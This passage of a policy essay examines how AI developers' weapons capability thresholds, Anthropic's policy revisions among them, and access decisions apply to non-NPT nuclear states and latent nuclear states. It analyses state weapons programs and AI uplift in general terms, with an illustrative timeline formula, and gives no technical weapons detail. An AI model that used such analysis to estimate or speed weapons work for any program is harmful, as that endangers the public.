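# India, Pakistan, Israel and latent nuclear states in AI weapons thresholds and access decisions

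## Which states fall between ally and adversary

Several companies that build advanced AI models have published rules for what they will do if a model becomes able to help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Some of these rules mention governments as well as terrorists and lone individuals. Companies and governments also decide who may use the strongest models, often country by country. Applying the rules and deciding access are both easy when the country is Britain, a close American ally, or North Korea, an adversary under heavy sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel are harder cases because they have nuclear weapons but have not joined the main treaty on them, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Iran, Japan and South Korea are difficult for a different reason, which is that they have no nuclear weapons but have much of what they would need to build them.

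*Uplift* is the help an AI model gives an actor beyond what that actor could already do with other tools and people. The same model can therefore give a lot of uplift to one user and almost none to another. For example, an answer that saves a student a month in the library would help a national laboratory very little if its staff wrote the books there. So estimating uplift for a government requires knowing what scientists, test records, foreign helpers and other AI models it already has, and outsiders rarely know this well.

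A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability, defined in advance, at which a developer has said it will apply stronger protections. The developer tests new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer tightens security around the model and adds model protections, meaning the filters, refusals, monitoring and vetting that limit what users can get from it. (Developers usually call these "safeguards", a word that nuclear inspectors use for something else.) A weapons threshold often specifies whom the model would have to help. If that is a person with basic technical training, testers know roughly what the person could do without the model. That is harder to estimate for a *state program*, a government-run effort to develop or improve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because it could have anything from a few physicists to a laboratory like Los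 Alamos.

An *access decision* is a developer's or government's choice about which countries, institutions or people may use a model. A company makes one when it lists the countries where it will open accounts, and a government makes one when it requires an export license. Access can be partial. For example, a developer can sell the ordinary version of a model in a country but withhold a stronger one. It can also grant one laboratory there an exemption, which lets a vetted user work with relaxed filters.

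A threshold that mentions state programs does not specify which states it means. Read literally, it covers every government with a weapons program, so a developer would have to treat help to the American arsenal as being as dangerous as help to the North Korean one. A narrower reading needs a list of states or a rule for making one. The rule could be based on a state's status under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or on its relations with the United States. A *gray-zone state* is one that these two rules would treat differently, or for which neither rule gives an answer.

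### The treaty's two categories

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Under the treaty, every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it has built since. The definition does not depend on membership, so it covered France and China even though, as Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts, they at first declined to join.

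The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but it sets no deadline for giving up their weapons. They must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In exchange, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and scientific information.

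Article I's ban on help covers any non-nuclear-weapon state, including those that never joined the treaty. The United States may work with Britain on warhead design because the treaty counts Britain as a nuclear-weapon state. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a British warhead program that runs in parallel with an American one. The same help to India would breach Article I, though India has had the bomb for decades. The article binds governments rather than companies, so it does not by itself tell an AI developer what to do. But a developer who says "India is a nuclear-weapon state anyway" is not using the treaty's definition.

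India and Pakistan also cannot become recognized nuclear-weapon states by signing the treaty, because they first tested devices in 1974 and 1998, after the cut-off. Admitting them with that status would require amending the treaty, which takes a majority of all members, including all five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Without an amendment, they can join only by giving up their arsenals, as South Africa did. According to Bunk, South Africa dismantled its six warheads in 1989, and it joined the treaty two years later.

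India, Pakistan and Israel are the non-NPT nuclear states, but their positions differ somewhat. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, then tested openly in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. It has since put part of its civilian nuclear industry under IAEA safeguards, and since 2008 it has had an exception to the rules nuclear exporters apply to non-members. Pakistan also tested openly in 1998 but has no such exception. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

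North Korea fits none of these descriptions. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, according to the Nuclear Museum, and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. Kristensen and Korda put its arsenal at about 60 warheads in January 2026. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, which is one reason diplomats seldom group them with North Korea. South Sudan has never joined either and has no nuclear weapons, so staying out is not in itself a sign of a weapons program.

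### Latency, and why ability is not intention

*Nuclear latency* is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them fairly quickly. The state needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) or the plants to make it, the knowledge to turn that material into a working weapon, and a missile or aircraft that can carry the weapon. A latent state has enough of these that the main remaining step is a political decision rather than decades of industrial work.

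Most public estimates of how close a state is to a bomb look only at fissile material, which is hard to get and comparatively easy to count. The IAEA counts it in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one weapon. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), Ariel Levite and Toby Dalton, nuclear policy scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, warn that this shortcut can mislead badly. They list five things a state must bring together: the three ingredients above, armed forces able to handle and protect the weapons, and a political strategy for the whole enterprise. The IAEA's mandate covers only fissile material and the activities around it, and no other international body has a formal mandate to check the rest. That unchecked remainder includes the knowledge needed to build a weapon, which is where an AI model could help most, since it cannot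 supply uranium.

The harder problem is intention. A country with a large nuclear power industry and a space program may acquire most of the ingredients without wanting a bomb, and from outside it can look much like a country that does want one. Levite and Dalton handle this by splitting the vocabulary. They keep "latency" for states that accumulated the ability as a by-product, with no plan to use it. They speak of "hedging" where a government builds up the ability on purpose and holds back for the time being. Their "threshold state" is an advanced hedger, able to produce at least one device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. (That threshold has nothing to do with the capability thresholds of AI developers. "Latent state" is the safer term for the whole range, so long as one remembers that it describes ability and leaves intention open.)

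Japan and Iran would rank close together if states were judged only by how quickly they could build a nuclear weapon, but they differ in apparent purpose. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, and they find little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans to. Before the attacks of 2025, Iran had enriched several bombs' worth of uranium to near weapons grade, for which they see no plausible civilian purpose. They concede that judgments about purpose are subjective. Two experts with the same facts and no political motive can still disagree about how close a state is to a weapon, and government assessments are also shaped by the politics of the people who read them.

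The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its non-nuclear-weapon members to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but does not define the phrase. The negotiators understood that a state could come quite close to a weapon while technically complying. A developer can therefore infer less about a state's intentions from its legal compliance than it might expect.

### Six states side by side

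The table below lists each state's treaty status, weapons or materials, and formal standing with Washington. The warhead figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Japan's plutonium figure is its own declaration to the IAEA for the end of 2024, which Friederike Frieß and colleagues reproduce in an appendix to the same SIPRI chapter. The Iran figure comes from the IAEA board report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

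| State | NPT status | Warheads or fissile material | Formal relation to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | About 190 warheads | "Major Defense Partner" since 2016; no mutual defense treaty |
| Pakistan | Never joined | About 170 warheads | "Major non-NATO ally" since 2004; no mutual defense treaty |
| Israel | Never joined | About 90 warheads, which it does not acknowledge | "Major non-NATO ally" since 1987; no mutual defense treaty |
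| Iran | Member, without the right to nuclear weapons; in breach of its IAEA safeguards agreement, by a board finding of June 2025 | No known warheads; 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025 | No diplomatic relations since 1980; under US sanctions |
| Japan | Member, without the right to nuclear weapons | No warheads; 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, 8.6 tonnes of it in Japan and the rest in France and Britain | Mutual defense treaty, signed 1960 |
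| South Korea | Member, without the right to nuclear weapons | No warheads; no entry of its own in SIPRI's tables of fissile stocks | Mutual defense treaty, signed 1953 |

These numbers vary in reliability. Japan's is an official declaration, while the warhead counts are outside estimates. Kristensen and Korda consider Israel's count especially uncertain because so little public information exists. Iran's figure is the IAEA's estimate of the stock as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. A year later, the agency could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of what remained. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites in November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

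The three arsenals are also still changing, and the definition of a state program includes improving weapons as well as inventing them. Kristensen and Korda raised their estimate for India by ten warheads in a year. They describe both India and Pakistan as working toward missiles that carry several warheads each. They write that Israel is believed to be modernizing its arsenal, and in 2025 it stepped up construction at its Dimona nuclear site for an undisclosed purpose. All three countries could therefore still gain from a capable model, even though they already have nuclear weapons.

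A state's treaty status does not predict its relations with the United States, as the second and fourth columns of the table show. Iran joined the treaty and has had an IAEA safeguards agreement in force since 1974, but it is under US sanctions and the United States has bombed it twice in two years. Israel never joined and has a nuclear arsenal it will not discuss, yet it is one of Washington's closest partners. A developer that went strictly by treaty membership would rank Iran above Israel and India unless it added a rule about compliance. A developer that went strictly by friendship with the United States would put Israel beside Japan, though Israel has about 90 warheads and Japan has promised never to have any.

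The word "ally" also covers different kinds of commitment. Japan and South Korea have treaties that commit the United States to their defense. Israel and Pakistan are both "major non-NATO allies", a designation in American law that eases arms sales and joint defense research but carries no promise of protection. Pakistan therefore has the same formal title as Israel and ranks above India, which has a designation of its own but no alliance. I doubt anyone who deals with these governments would accept that ranking as a guide to who should get a powerful AI model.

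 Actual trust between these governments follows a different order from the titles.

Both columns can change, the treaty column quickly. Any NPT member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal in November. Alliances change more slowly, but they directly affect which states stay non-nuclear. Bunk describes how the United States reaffirmed its protection of allies in Europe and Asia that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Some allies that now doubt that protection want to regain the option of building them. Levite and Dalton note that many South Korean politicians are urging their country to develop nuclear latency, by which they openly mean the capability to build nuclear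 weapons.

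## What AI developers' thresholds say about state programs

In March 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, adopted a capability threshold that explicitly mentioned state programs. Eleven months later it removed the word "state". Other developers have mostly described the people a model might help by their skill or money and left governments out. Readers therefore have to infer whether help to India's or Israel's arsenal would count from wording written about other actors.

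### How Anthropic's wording changed

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's published rules for dangerous capabilities, set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use these weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can substantially advance the weapons work of "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)", for example by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes, or sharply lowering technical barriers.

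The lower threshold required the ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level") protections, meant to stop misuse and theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic expected the higher threshold to require ASL-4, which would include security against theft by states, but had not yet worked out the details. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), released two months later, kept the wording on state programs.

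Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The higher threshold in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applied to models that could significantly help "threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". That description can fit a state program, so governments stayed in scope. But the threshold now covered only chemical and biological weapons that might do far more damage than the COVID-19 pandemic.

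The rewrite also reduced what Anthropic must do when a model reaches the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, notes that the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at both of its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic moved security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it cannot commit to following them alone.

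That change matters especially for state programs, because a government with a capable intelligence service might steal a model that no company would sell it. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged that most attackers would find it difficult to steal its models, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that judgment.

Anthropic changed the threshold again in May 2026, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the new text. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons. In practice, a well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model for the whole process, from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

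Footnotes define most of these terms. A well-resourced team is, for example, a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international universities. The "small number" of specialists means hundreds. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapons are those that could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A team with millions of dollars has less money than most national weapons programs, so the threshold's "well-resourced" team resembles a small secret project or a rich private group more than a defense ministry.

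Anthropic's policy covers governments and weapons in general under a separate threshold. This applies to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, including weapons development. For such models, Anthropic recommends that no user should become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, including teams backed by "top-tier states". An AI system that could do most of the work of a warhead laboratory would seem to qualify. For now, though, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, because its models are probably strongest there and progress is easier to measure. Those tests could miss a model that was excellent at weapons physics but mediocre at AI research.

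### Whether the May revision weakened the threshold

Two days after the May change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 with a system card, a report on the developer's tests of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows the old and new thresholds side by side and calls the change a "clarification" of what the company had always intended. Anthropic adds that its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. But Anthropic (2026) writes in its public log of policy changes that the update "revises" the threshold.

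The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, objected to the word "clarification" in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) because he considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross, which weakens the policy. The old text could count any significant help, while the new one requires that the model replace a world-leading specialist and that the team be able to complete the entire project. Mowshowitz thinks the missing specialist is only one of many barriers that together protect the world. He presumes that a well-funded national program would have a chance with a group of second-tier virologists. If he is right, a model could help such a program a great deal without replacing any of the few hundred specialists Anthropic's threshold refers to. He can see why someone might take Anthropic's position, but he wants the company to disclose publicly if a model crosses the old threshold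 and not the new one.

Two changes in the May text make the threshold easier to reach, so "strictly harder" is somewhat overstated. The February text required weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the May text accepts comparable damage. The May text also fixes the comparison at the AI models of 2023, so a new model cannot be judged harmless merely because its competitors are just as good. For a state program, these changes probably matter less than the change in what kind of help counts. A government laboratory that already employs good specialists would mostly gain speed from a model. The 2025 text counted speed explicitly, but the 2026 text counts only the replacement of people the laboratory may already have.

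The situation Mowshowitz described may since have come up. In the card for Mythos 5, a later and stronger model, Anthropic judges that the model does not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but admits that this judgment is much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without its protections "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to what the February threshold described, but it does not quite show that Mythos 5 crossed it. The February text also required weapons far worse than COVID-19, and the sentence about Mythos 5 does not specify how bad the weapons would be. The March 2025 text had no such minimum, so it is hard to see how a model with this description could stay below that threshold.

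Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the successor, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It describes rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons, an assumption Mowshowitz disputes.

The wording has affected ordinary users less than this dispute might suggest. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give a malicious actor abilities available nowhere else. An update in August cut interruptions by about 85% in testing, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model. So the company already filters much of what it has promised to filter once a model crosses the threshold. If a model did cross it, the company would also have to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon,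 draft recommendations for detecting them early and share both with policymakers.

Filters also work only when they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that document for security specialists, the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Once it did, it raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

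### What the tests can show about a government

The February Risk Report summarizes an earlier round of tests, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet provide uplift to already well-resourced actors in making novel chemical and biological weapons. In one trial, PhD-level scientists used the model to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the higher level of danger. In another, a bioengineering and biosecurity specialist questioned the model over two days about ideas for weapons. The testers generally found it useful for fast, broad research. They did not find that it could consistently produce new insights, and they noted invented citations and poor judgment about which ideas were plausible.

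The model's results were less reassuring on questions about creatively engineering harmless biological agents, a stand-in for weapons work. It scored 0.603, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. Anthropic called this a weak signal because it did not know what score would indicate real danger.

These trials used individual scientists working for short periods. A state program has laboratories, staff who can check a model's work for mistakes, and years to try again. The faults that made the virus plans fail would delay such a program but might not stop it. The gain in speed and breadth that the testers reported helps an organization with many projects more than it helps one person with a plan. The published tests therefore probably understate the help a government could get from the same model, though nobody outside such a program can tell by how much. Anthropic concedes that this threat is "inherently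 difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations".

### Why nuclear weapons dropped out

None of these tests concerns nuclear weapons, the kind that India, Pakistan and Israel have. In a footnote to its February Risk Report, Anthropic says it used to group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together but has decided to focus on the first two "for the time being". It reasons that knowledge can speed up the development of those two much more, whereas the main obstacle to radiological and nuclear weapons is access to materials. Anthropic also says it is working closely with the US Department of Energy, which oversees the American warhead laboratories, to ensure that it models nuclear risks adequately.

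The August Risk Report kept the same scope, as the list of threat models in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* confirms. In a separate compliance framework, Anthropic prioritizes biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research, but again not nuclear weapons.

The materials argument is most convincing for a terrorist group, and less so for a state that already owns reactors and enrichment plants. Anthropic's usage policy still forbids help with nuclear weapons, so the omission of a nuclear threshold permits nothing new. But the company has no published level of nuclear ability in a model at which it would strengthen its protections. For the non-NPT nuclear states, whose known programs are nuclear, this removes most of what the 2025 threshold covered.

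### Which programs count as prohibited

To set a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, a developer still has to decide whose programs concern it. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic writes that it is worried about "moderately well-resourced programs" and notes that such programs are prohibited internationally, referring to the Biological Weapons Convention (opened for signature in 1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993). As evidence that secret programs exist anyway, it cites nine pages of the US State Department's 2025 report on compliance with arms control agreements.

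In recent years, the State Department's reports in this series have discussed Russia, North Korea, China and Iran under the Biological Weapons Convention. The department has assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs. It has expressed concern about activities or intentions in China and Iran, but has been less certain that either has a program today. The United States has separately found Iran in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iran is the only gray-zone state among these four countries, which do not include India, Pakistan, Israel, Japan or South Korea.

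Anthropic has since used a vaguer source. Its August post on Fable 5 cites the judgment in the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical programs, but does not name those states. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, says he believes that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons. He wants to keep their researchers away from the most capable models. He does not mention Iran there, so the accusation against the only gray-zone state that American officials have accused is less firm.

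A test based on prohibition works well for countries that have joined the treaties. Most of the gray-zone states have.

| State | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Promise under the NPT not to build nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Member | Member; declared a stockpile and destroyed it by 2009 | No |
| Pakistan | Member | Member | No |
| Israel | Never signed | Signed in 1993, never ratified | No |
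| Iran | Member | Member | Yes |
| Japan | Member | Member | Yes |
| South Korea | Member | Member | Yes |

Israel is the exception because it has neither signed nor joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so a biological weapons program, if it had one, would not breach that treaty. It has signed but not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its signature obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but does not bind it to the full terms or subject it to inspections. Israel has joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, with reservations, but that agreement bans only the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, not their possession.

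A developer that relied on treaty breaches would therefore treat the same activity as prohibited in India and as legally unsettled in Israel. Israel's absence from the State Department's treaty compliance report does not resolve this, because such a report would be unlikely to cover a country that has not joined the treaties. A developer can avoid the problem by treating all biological and chemical weapons programs as prohibited, whoever runs them. Anthropic's phrase "internationally prohibited" can be read this way, and the company probably intended that meaning.

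The same test would work badly if Anthropic brought nuclear weapons back into its thresholds. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits any nuclear weapons program in Japan, South Korea or Iran and does not bind India, Pakistan or Israel. In 1998 the UN Security Council called on India and Pakistan to stop developing nuclear weapons, but it did not invoke its enforcement powers. Read strictly, a rule against prohibited programs would cover a hypothetical Japanese bomb but not the roughly 450 warheads that India, Pakistan and Israel already have.

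### Other developers, the European code and California's law

Developers revise their frameworks often, so the dates below matter. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" threshold for models that help people with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats. Its "Critical" threshold includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The framework does not distinguish between an expert in a state laboratory and one working alone. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, also tracked nuclear and radiological risks. The 2025 version moved them to a list of subjects for further research, ten months before Anthropic dropped them from its thresholds.

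Google DeepMind's threshold still covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the threshold concerns uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that leads to additional harm on a severe scale. A poor state's program might fit that description. It would be odd to call a state with an established nuclear arsenal medium resourced, except in comparison with the United States or Russia.

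Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covers chemical and biological weapons and grades the people a model might help by skill. Amazon's framework from the same month includes nuclear weapons, but its threshold is enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Nuclear-armed governments already have experts, so helping them would fall outside Amazon's threshold.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader. Companies that sign it must assess the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by lowering the barriers for "malicious actors" and increasing the impact they could achieve. Impact matters for established programs because a state that already has a weapon can still make it more destructive. But the Code does not specify when a government is a malicious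 actor, and European governments would be unlikely to give the same answer for Israel as for Iran. The EU's AI Act, on which the Code is based, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. That exemption applies to systems rather than the general-purpose models they are built on, so it does not clearly release a developer from assessing what its model could do for a foreign arsenal.

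California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most explicit about governments. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and handle "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model can contribute, for example, by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

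The federal government here is the US government, so lawful work for the US arsenal falls outside the definition. The law has no matching exclusion for any other government, and on its face it treats a British warhead laboratory the same way as an Iranian one. Anthropic also treats the US government differently by offering its models, without the weapons filters, to people with American security clearances on classified networks.

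Two features of SB 53 soften the consequences for foreign programs. First, it is a transparency law, so a developer has to describe how it deals with the risk but does not have to refuse the customer. Second, the definition depends on an incident with victims. A developer could argue that helping a stable deterrent creates no material risk of such an incident, because warheads that stay in storage hurt nobody. That argument would be easier to make for Britain than for India and Pakistan, which fought each other as recently as May 2025. It would also require the developer to judge how likely a government is to use its weapons, which few AI companies are equipped to do.

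### Five states under each wording

Once a model crosses a threshold, the resulting protections apply to everyone, including users in countries with no weapons program. The question for India, Pakistan, Israel and latent nuclear states is therefore whether helping their programs would be enough to cross the threshold.

Whether Anthropic's 2025 wording covers these states depends on the phrase "moderately resourced", which the company did not define with a budget or a list of countries. Compared with the United States and Russia, which have thousands of warheads each, India, Pakistan and Israel would all count as moderately resourced. But relative to what a weapons program needs, India and Pakistan have more than moderate resources, since they have already paid for their plants, made their fissile material, trained their scientists and tested nuclear devices. By that second measure, the phrase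 better fits a country like Iran, which has expert staff but whose facilities have been bombed.

Taken literally, the second reading oddly implies that help to a struggling program would trigger the threshold, while help to a strong one, which could turn it into weapons sooner, would not. This matters less in practice, because a model good enough to teach India's weapons scientists something would usually help a weaker program too, and so trigger the threshold anyway. The exception is help that only an established program can use, such as analysis that depends on a country's own test records. The examples Anthropic gave in 2025 also favor the wider reading, since only a program that already exists has "existing processes" to accelerate.

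Japan is hard to classify under any threshold worded in terms of programs, because it has no weapons program to uplift. If it decided to start one, it could immediately draw on one of the world's most advanced nuclear industries, so the program would spend hardly any time as a moderately resourced one before becoming well-resourced.

The table applies the main wordings to all five states. The entries are interpretations, since none of the texts mentions these countries.

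| Wording | India and Pakistan | Israel | Iran | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025: moderately resourced state programs, all four kinds of weapon | Probably covered, as existing programs | Probably covered | Covered | Only if it started a program |
| Anthropic, May 2026: replacing scarce experts on novel chemical or biological weapons | Nuclear work not covered | Nuclear work not covered; treaty test unclear for the rest | Nuclear work not covered; US concerns about biological work | Nothing to cover at present |
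| OpenAI, April 2025: novices or experts, biological and chemical | Nuclear work not covered | Nuclear work not covered | Nuclear work not covered | Nothing to cover at present |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: low to medium resourced actors, all four kinds | Doubtful, probably too well resourced | Doubtful, probably too well resourced | Possibly covered | Too well resourced if it started |
| EU Code, July 2025: malicious actors, all four kinds | Depends on who counts as malicious | Depends on who counts as malicious | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
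| SB 53: expert-level help with any of the four kinds, if a mass-casualty incident is foreseeable | Covered if use or an accident is a material risk | Covered if use or an accident is a material risk | Covered on the same condition | Covered on the same condition |

India's and Pakistan's nuclear programs were probably within Anthropic's threshold in 2025 and are outside it now, even though both countries have kept developing their arsenals and Anthropic's models have become much stronger. The change followed from a judgment about which kinds of weapons development are sped up most by knowledge. Anthropic made that judgment with terrorists and small secret programs in mind, and did not present the change as a decision about India or Pakistan.

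## How much AI could help depends on what a program already has

A government that wants its first nuclear weapon has to obtain fissile material, and it has to design the weapon and make its other parts. AI can help more with the second task, because much of it is reading, calculating, planning and checking. Whether that help brings the weapon closer depends on which task takes longer.

### The time to a first weapon

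A simple formula shows why:

T = max(M, W) + I

T is the time in months from the decision to build a weapon until the first one is ready. M is the time the government needs to obtain enough fissile material, and W is the time its scientists and engineers need for weapons work. The two jobs run in parallel, so only the slower one affects the total. I is the time for integration, when the program combines the material with the other parts.

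Suppose AI speeds up a share k of the weapons work by a factor s. The rest takes as long as before, so W shrinks to:

W′ = W[(1 − k) + k/s]

If k is 0.5 and s is 4, half the weapons work goes four times as fast, and all of it together takes 62.5% as long as before. The table applies this calculation to three imaginary programs. All the numbers, including k and s, are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real country.

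| Program | M | W | I | T without AI | W with AI | T with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has material and past weapons work | 1 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Has material, no past weapons work | 3 | 24 | 6 | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Has no material program | 60 | 24 | 3 | 63 | 15 | 63 |

Both programs with material finish 30% sooner. The one without past weapons work saves more time (nine months, compared with four and a half for the other) because it had more work left to speed up. The program without material finishes no sooner, because its weapons work ends after 15 months instead of 24 but it then has to wait for the material.

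Even so, AI would let the program without material start weapons work nine months later and still finish on the same day. A government can often explain an enrichment plant as civilian, but weapons work has fewer innocent explanations. A later start would therefore leave other countries less time to notice and react.

The share of the work that AI can speed up matters more than how much AI speeds it up. With k at 0.5, the second program would still need 18 months even if AI were infinitely fast, three fewer than in the table. If AI could instead speed up 80% of the work by the same factor of four, the total would fall to 15.6 months. So a model that improves at tasks it already does well adds less than one that can take on new tasks.

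Latent states gain most by this measure, because they have material or can get it quickly and still have weapons work to do. The formula does not include intentions or alliances, so a trusted state gains as much as a distrusted one with the same M, W and I. A developer that ranked countries only by how much sooner a model would give them a first weapon could therefore place Japan near the top.

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) points in a similar direction. It combined interviews and a workshop with a survey in which 20 to 42 people answered each question on nuclear weapons. The experts broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning it helps most where a program already has expertise and resources. But Bajema and Zarka expect AI to do more for countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons than for established nuclear powers, which have already optimized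 their designs. Both views can be right if the largest gains go to countries with a strong nuclear industry but no finished weapon. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and their answers were opinions rather than measurements.

### States that already have weapons

T does not apply to India, Pakistan and Israel, because they built their first weapons decades ago. AI could still shorten the time they need to field an improved missile or warhead. It could also affect the size of their arsenals, or make them more confident, without a test explosion, that a weapon works.

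The clearest public example of faster development comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that runs the country's warhead laboratories. In June, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its laboratories had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. The agency says the work was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. Scientists dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two successful tests in May.

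The announcement is promotional and does not separate AI's contribution from that of the supercomputers and printers. Aires Tide is a proof of concept rather than a weapon in service. India could not expect the same gain just from buying access to a commercial model, since the American project drew on two flagship supercomputers and the staff of four weapons sites. But the example suggests that an established program can use AI in ways a beginner cannot, because it already has the laboratories, factories and test ranges to build and test a new design.

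Confidence in nuclear weapons without explosive testing depends on data as well as computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants in a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists in Washington thought AI might automate parts of weapons research where a program has a lot of data, such as simulations of explosions, aging and safety. The United States has data from more than a thousand nuclear tests. India and Pakistan have declared about six explosions each, and Israel has acknowledged none. These three countries would benefit greatly from better simulations, but they have little test data to train or check them. A general-purpose model could provide the missing data only by helping someone steal it. Bajema and Zarka warn that classified design information becomes more exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks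 as laboratories digitize it.

If better simulations lead a government to trust their results, it has less reason to conduct nuclear tests, which India and Pakistan last did in 1998. But it might also be more willing to deploy a new design that it has never tested.

Arsenal size depends mainly on how much fissile material a country produces and how many weapons its leaders want. AI could modestly increase the supply of fissile material by helping reactors and plants run with fewer breakdowns. It could also make leaders want more weapons, even if it doesn't help their program build them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI may help an attacker find hidden weapons, which would weaken some countries' ability to retaliate. A government that feared this might build more warheads or launchers. A test of whether a model helps weapons scientists would not detect that effect.

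Some AI help with an arsenal may reduce danger, for example by preventing accidents. The roundtable participants considered AI in research and development less risky than AI that advises leaders in a crisis. But they were mostly discussing the American arsenal, and an Indian official would probably worry more than they did about AI helping Pakistan's weapons designers.

### Whether materials are the bottleneck

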